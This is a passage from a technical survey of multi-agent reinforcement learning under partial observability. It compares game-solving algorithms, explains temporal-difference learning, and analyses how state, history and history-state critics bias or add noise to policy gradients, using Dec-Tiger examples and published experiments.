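| Recycling robots, 10 | 505; 0.07 | 3,232; 0.06 | 1,249; 0.15 |
| Recycling robots, 100 | 4,180; 0.68 | out of time | 13,087; 2 |
| Adversarial tiger, 10 | 824; 0.24 | 956; 0.18 | 3,901; 0.3 |

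A fourth method, heuristic search value iteration, ran out of time beyond five steps on matching pennies and beyond three on the other games.

CPI clearly scales better than PBVI, but PBVI reaches lower exploitability on ten-step adversarial tiger, which Escudie and colleagues attribute to that game rewarding broad coverage. The comparison with CFR+ depends partly on whether the times include measuring exploitability, as they do here. CPI gets exploitability from its own calculations, while CFR+ has to compute it separately. Without that computation, CFR+ takes 556 on ten-step adversarial tiger, less than CPI's 824. An exploitability of 0.68 on the 100-step recycling game is still far from an equilibrium, since the game's value is only about 4.9.

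The theorem that CPI converges to a Nash equilibrium requires step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. It also requires well-behaved noise, linear programs that approximate the ideal direction of improvement closely enough, and exploration that covers the relevant situations. The proof chooses a separate, sufficiently small step size for each time step of the game, so that changing a later rule can't cancel an improvement to an earlier one. The printed algorithm differs from the proof here, because it uses one step-size schedule for all time steps.

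### When one player commits first

A step-by-step maximum can fail even when both players see the state. Backward induction fails this way in the leader–follower games that Dibangoye and colleagues studied in 2025, where the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

Suppose the follower first decides whether to invest. If it doesn't, each player gets 1. If it does, the leader either shares, which gives each player 2, or takes everything, which gives the leader 3 and the follower 0. At the last step, taking everything is best for the leader. A follower who expects this won't invest, so the leader gets 1. A leader who commits to sharing half the time makes the follower just willing to invest, and gets 2.5 on average. The leader's best rule for the last step therefore depends on how it affects the follower's earlier decision.

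Dibangoye and colleagues prove that the problem remains even when the leader's rule changes at only one step and the long-term values are correct. They restore a recursion by letting the leader plan over the credible sets described earlier. The leader's reward stays at zero until the last step, when the recursion finds the follower behaviour with the highest total reward for the follower and gives the leader its own reward from that behaviour. This preserves the leader's optimal value, but the sets can become very large. Finding the leader's best deterministic policy is NP-hard even among policies that react only to the current state.

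## Learning the value function from sampled play

Solving the recursions directly requires knowing the transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards. When these are unknown, or when there are too many pairs of hidden state and joint history to list, a program can estimate the values from many games played by the agents.

### From the recursion to a learning rule

Let V̂(s,h) be the current estimate of the history-state value. The agents take joint action a after joint history h, receive a reward r, and the game moves to the pair (s′,hao). The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the difference between what this one step suggests and the old estimate:

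δ = r + γ V̂(s′,hao) − V̂(s,h).

The program then moves the estimate a small part of the way towards the new figure,

V̂(s,h) ← V̂(s,h) + αδ,

where the step size α lies between 0 and 1. The Bellman recursion averages r + γV over every joint action, next state and joint observation. The learning rule uses one sample at a time. Because the agents are actually playing, each outcome turns up with the right probability, and many small updates do the averaging.

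When the estimates are correct, the TD error is zero on average but not in each game. In Dec-Tiger under the running policy, the value at time 1 is 14.70 if the tiger is on the left and both agents have heard left. They listen again and receive a reward of −2. If both hear left, the TD error is −2 + 20 − 14.70 = 3.30. If only one hears right, the error is −7.70, and if both do, it is −18.70. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.7225, 0.255 and 0.0225, these errors add up to zero.

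Estimates for the last step depend only on real rewards, since the value after it is zero. Earlier estimates depend on later ones, so they tend to become accurate after the later ones do, much as in the backward calculation. If a neural network replaces the table, the program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error, which also changes the estimates for similar histories.

### Actors and critics

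A critic is a learned estimate of a value function, used to train a policy, which is called the actor. Training usually takes place in a simulator, which must track the hidden state and everything the agents observe to run, so the critic can use both. After training, the designer discards the critic, and each actor chooses actions from its own history. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) allows training to use any information that the agents will lack after training, including one another's policies.

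The critic's values tell the program which actions to make more likely. For agent i, the program plays a game and computes

Σ_t γ^t Q(h_t,a_t) ∇ log π_i(a_{i,t} | h_{i,t}),

where ∇ log π_i is the direction in which the policy's parameters must change to make the chosen action more probable. Averaged over many games, this sum is the policy gradient, the direction that raises the team's expected reward fastest. Most programs replace Q with the TD error. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this amounts to subtracting the average value at that history, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make it less noisy.

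Lyu and colleagues compare four critics with different inputs for Dec-POMDPs. The last column gives each critic's correct value at time 1 in the running example, when the tiger is on the left and both agents have heard left.

| Critic's input | TD error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's history | r + γV̂(h_i a_i o_i) − V̂(h_i) | 7.19 |
| Joint history | r + γV̂(hao) − V̂(h) | 13.34 |
| State and joint history | r + γV̂(s′,hao) − V̂(s,h) | 14.70 |
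| State | r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) | 7.19, if the critic also knows the time |

The individual-history, joint-history and history-state critics should each satisfy the recursion derived earlier for the corresponding value. Lyu and colleagues prove that each recursion has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. This gives a second proof that the history-state value averages to the joint-history value, because the average satisfies the joint-history recursion and so must be its only solution.

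A joint-history critic has more information than any agent, but, as Amato stresses, it estimates the value of the decentralised policies that the agents follow. It does not maximise over joint actions at each joint history, so it avoids the over-optimistic values that such maximisation produces. If the agents have different rewards, each needs its own critic, which is why the MADDPG method trains one per agent.

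### A value for the state alone

MADDPG and another early method, COMA, made centralised critics popular, and many later methods copied COMA's use of the state as the critic's input. This is attractive because a game usually has far fewer states than joint histories. However, a critic with only the state as input assigns one value to each state, even when the history-state values for that state are very different. In Dec-Tiger, when the tiger is on the left and each agent has heard one sound, these values range from −30.325 to 14.70.

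To write a Bellman equation for that value, one needs the probability of each joint action given the state. With a time index this is well defined:

V_t(s) = Σ_a Pr(a_t = a | s_t = s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s,a) V_{t+1}(s′) ], with V_T = 0.

In the running example this gives 9.19 at time 2, 7.19 at time 1 and 5.19 at time 0, wherever the tiger is. The value at time 0 is the correct total because the recursion adds up the expected reward of every step. If we average V_t(s) over the states that can occur at time t, the reward term becomes the expected reward at that step. In the other term, the frequencies of states and joint actions at time t, combined with the transition probabilities, give exactly the frequencies of states at time t+1. The histories affect the expected rewards only through how often each state and joint action occur together.

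The state equation can still give the wrong value for a particular state and time, even as an average over histories. Suppose both agents listen at time 0 and both open the left door at time 1. At time 2, each opens the right door if its first sound was left, and otherwise listens. If the tiger was on the left at time 1, both agents probably heard left and will probably open a door at time 2, when the tiger's position has been reset and opening is a bad idea. The true average value at time 1 is −72.61 with the tiger on the left and 6.49 with it on the right. The state equation gives −68.06 and 1.94, because the tiger's new position gives no information about what the agents heard. Both pairs average −33.06, so the total from the start is −35.06 either way.

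#### Dropping the time index

Most programs train a state critic without giving it the time step as an input. Under the running policy, with the tiger on the left, the probability that both agents listen is 1 at times 0 and 1 but only 0.065 at time 2, so Pr(a | s) is not well defined. Lyu and colleagues extended Baisero and Amato's analysis of this problem to teams.

The action probabilities may never settle, and their average over all steps so far may not settle either. For example, if the agents alternate between two actions in blocks whose lengths keep doubling, the share of time spent on each action never settles. Lyu and colleagues therefore weight each visit to a state by γ^t, which always gives definite probabilities, and the resulting equation has one solution.

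The untimed equation's solution can be wrong from the first step. In a version of Dec-Tiger that ends when a door opens, suppose the agents listen twice and then each opens the door its sounds favour, choosing at random if it heard one sound from each side. Each listening step is worth −2 and the last step is worth −12.175 on average, so the policy's value is −2 − 2 − 12.175 = −16.175. With γ = 1, the untimed equation turns listening at two of the three steps into a 2/3 chance of listening again after each listen. The agents would then listen three times on average instead of twice, giving a value of −18.175.

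The error is larger later in the game. If both agents have heard left twice, listening once more and then opening the right door is worth 17.93. (Lyu and colleagues print 19.93, which leaves out the penalty for listening.) The state critic still gives −18.175.

### What a state critic does to the policy

Adding the time index does not fix the underlying problem. If two joint histories lead to the same joint belief, any function of the state alone has the same average after both. It therefore cannot match the values of both histories when they differ, as the −100 and −2 do at a belief of 0.5 in the running example.

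Lyu and colleagues prove that errors in the value do not, in general, cancel out in the policy gradient, but their numerical example does not show this. It compares two gradients for an agent that opens a door at the last step, based on average values of −0.854 and 4.465. Recomputing the second value from their tables gives about −0.87, which matches the first apart from rounding. No bias can arise at the last step, because the value of a joint action there is just its reward, which depends only on the state.

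The bias appears one step earlier, when actions also affect what the agents will know. Suppose each agent in Dec-Tiger can also cover its ears. This costs nothing and leaves the tiger where it is, but the agent then hears left or right at random. The agents follow the running policy and only rarely try the new action. Ann has heard left at time 1 and Bob is about to listen:

| Ann's action at time 1 | True value | Value from the timed state critic |
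|---|---|---|
| Listen | 7.19 | 7.19 |
| Cover her ears | −0.41 | 8.19 |

If Ann covers her ears, the team gains 1 in reward, but she later treats a meaningless sound as evidence. The state critic assigns the last step a value of 9.19 regardless of what Ann has heard, so its estimates include the gain but not the loss from acting on that sound. Training on these values would push her to stop listening. Lyu and colleagues explain that, more generally, gathering information has no purpose when the state is already known, so a critic that receives only the state cannot reward it.

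### Bias and variance

The history-based critics all give the same expected gradient. Lyu and colleagues prove this using the averaging relations between the values. Agent i's policy depends only on h_i, so averaging the gradient over everything else turns the history-state value into the joint-history value, and that into the individual-history value.

More information in the critic therefore doesn't help the agents coordinate, at least in expectation. In the one-step Climb Game, for example, two agents each choose from three actions. They earn 11 if both choose the first, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If both begin by choosing at random, the first agent's three actions are worth −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average. A joint critic can represent the reward of 11, but the gradient still averages over the partner's choices and favours the third action. In 50 runs with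 each type of critic, the agents converged on both choosing the third action, which earns 5, whereas a central controller found the pair of actions that earns 11.

The choice of critic does affect the variance of the gradient, which is how much the gradient from one sampled game scatters around its average. In the running example, Ann can choose to listen at time 1 after hearing left. An individual-history critic always gives this choice a value of 7.19. A joint-history critic gives 13.34 or −10.775, depending on what Bob heard, with a standard deviation of 10.5. A history-state critic gives 14.70, −10.775 or −30.325, with a standard deviation of 12.4. Ann's policy can't respond to these differences, so they add noise to her gradient.

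The partner's random actions add noise in the same way. In another small game, cereal with milk earns 3 and cereal with vodka earns 0. If the partner picks the drink at random, a joint critic values cereal at 3 or 0, depending on the drink, while an individual critic always values it at 1.5.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the order in the Dec-Tiger example holds in general. The history-state critic's gradient varies at least as much as the joint-history critic's, which varies at least as much as the individual-history critic's. For a state critic, they prove only that its gradient varies at least as much as the joint-history critic's when its values are unbiased. A biased state critic's gradient can vary less. For example, the timed state critic gives Ann's listening a value of 7.19 every time.

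All these theorems assume perfectly accurate critics, so whenever the policies change, the critic must match their new values exactly before the next gradient step. Lyu and colleagues call this unrealistic. The assumption also removes the main reason for giving a critic the state, which is to make the values easier to learn. The theorems compare the noise in the gradient once the values have been learned.

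### The experiments

Lyu and colleagues brought together work they had published since 2021 and tested the critics on grid worlds, navigation tasks and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. They ran each method 20 times and reported most results as learning curves.

The individual-history and joint-history critics performed about equally well on most tasks, and the individual-history critic did better on the rest. In Dec-Tiger, agents trained with the joint-history critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door on the first step, for an average reward of −15. In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, enlarging the grid from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 hurt the joint-history critic more. Lyu and colleagues attribute these differences to the joint-history critic's extra variance. That fits the theory, but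 a joint-history critic also has a larger input to learn from, and the experiments don't separate the two causes.

Results for the state-only critic were mixed:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Predator and Prey | The history-state critic clearly beat critics with only the state or only histories, especially late in training |
| Recycling robots | No critic led the agents to cooperate on the large items |
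| Move Box | The state critic led agents to the distant target, worth 100, while both history-based critics settled for the near one, worth 10 |
| SMAC, with COMA | The state critic did best in most scenarios |

In Move Box, the bias happened to push the agents out of a poor equilibrium, but nothing in the theory implies that a biased gradient will point towards better policies.

The SMAC result matters more, because many researchers judged new methods by that benchmark. Lyu and colleagues attribute the result to how little information is hidden from the agents in SMAC. Each agent sees nearby units without error, and distant ones rarely affect what it should do. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation can therefore do well, so different histories leading to the same state have nearly the same value, and a state critic loses little accuracy by giving them all one value. They found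 the same weakness in several other popular benchmarks.

*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* tested this explanation in 2023 by introducing MessySMAC, a version of SMAC with noisy observations and more varied starting positions. The paper's method replaces the state with a learned summary of all the agents' memories. It was competitive with state-based methods on the original SMAC and better on MessySMAC and Dec-Tiger.

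Those state-based methods learn the optimal values for agents who can see the state. These values are too optimistic, like those of the over-informed controllers described earlier. If one step of Dec-Tiger remains, the tiger is on the right and the agents have heard different sides, these methods assign a value of 20 to opening the left door together. Given the joint history, opening that door is worth −15, less than listening.

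### Why state critics are still attractive

A particular long history may occur only once in a history critic's training, while a state critic is trained on the same states in game after game. The policies also keep changing during training, so the critic has to keep relearning, and a critic with a simple input can adjust faster. Lyu and colleagues accept this argument and observe that the critics with the best gradients in theory are often the hardest to learn, with the individual-history critic the extreme case because it has to average over everything the other agents may have seen and done.

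They recommend the history-state critic by default. In theory it has the noisiest gradient, but it is unbiased and can use the state to learn faster. In their experiments it did about as well as the others on most tasks and usually better on the complicated or less observable ones. When no simulator is available, they recommend individual-history critics.

### Results since 2025

In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) study why access to the state speeds up learning, which the theorems about perfect critics could not show. For a single agent with limited memory, they compare a critic that receives only the agent's memory state z with one that also receives the hidden state s, and bound the error of each after K updates.

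Three parts of the bound have the same form for both critics. The first comes from making only K updates and shrinks as K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. The second comes from approximating the values by a linear function of given features. The third comes from a mismatch between the situations the algorithm starts from and those it reaches some steps later.

The memory-only critic has an additional error, which Lambrechts and colleagues trace to aliasing, in which one memory state stands for several beliefs about the hidden state. The pair (s,z) is a Markov chain under a fixed policy, but z alone generally isn't. A TD update that uses only z therefore converges towards the solution of the wrong equation, and more data does not help. The untimed state critic's −18.175 in Dec-Tiger is the same kind of error, except that this critic has the state and lacks the memory.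 The aliasing error depends on the distance between the belief given z and the belief given the full history, multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.9. Adding the hidden state as an input removes this error.

The benefit carries over to the bound on the trained policy, but the error from fitting the critic's values may grow. The algorithm has to fit these values using features of the policy, which depend only on the memory and the action, and values that also vary with the hidden state can be harder to fit. The results also compare only upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. They assume linear approximation and a fixed rule for updating the memory, whereas most current systems learn their memory with a neural network.

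A critic may not need the whole state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that giving the critic any extra signal that depends on the state yields unbiased policy gradients. When the critic also keeps the history, this follows from the same averaging argument as before, since the expected reward given the history and the signal, averaged over the signal, is the expected reward given the history. The result is useful for training on real equipment, where a designer may have a few additional sensors but no access to the full state. Ebi and colleagues propose one test for choosing a signal before training and another for use afterwards, based on how much the signal improves value predictions. In their experiments, critics with well-chosen signals performed as well as or better than critics with the full state.

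Amato describes a similar result for teams by Marchesini and colleagues (2025) on value factorisation, in which each agent learns action values from its own history and another network combines them into a joint value. Feeding the state into the combining network introduces no bias, because the state adds to the histories instead of replacing them and the agents still choose actions from their own histories. However, some popular programs make that network's weights depend on the state but not the joint history. As a result, one such method, QPLEX, can no longer represent every joint value function that its theory covers.
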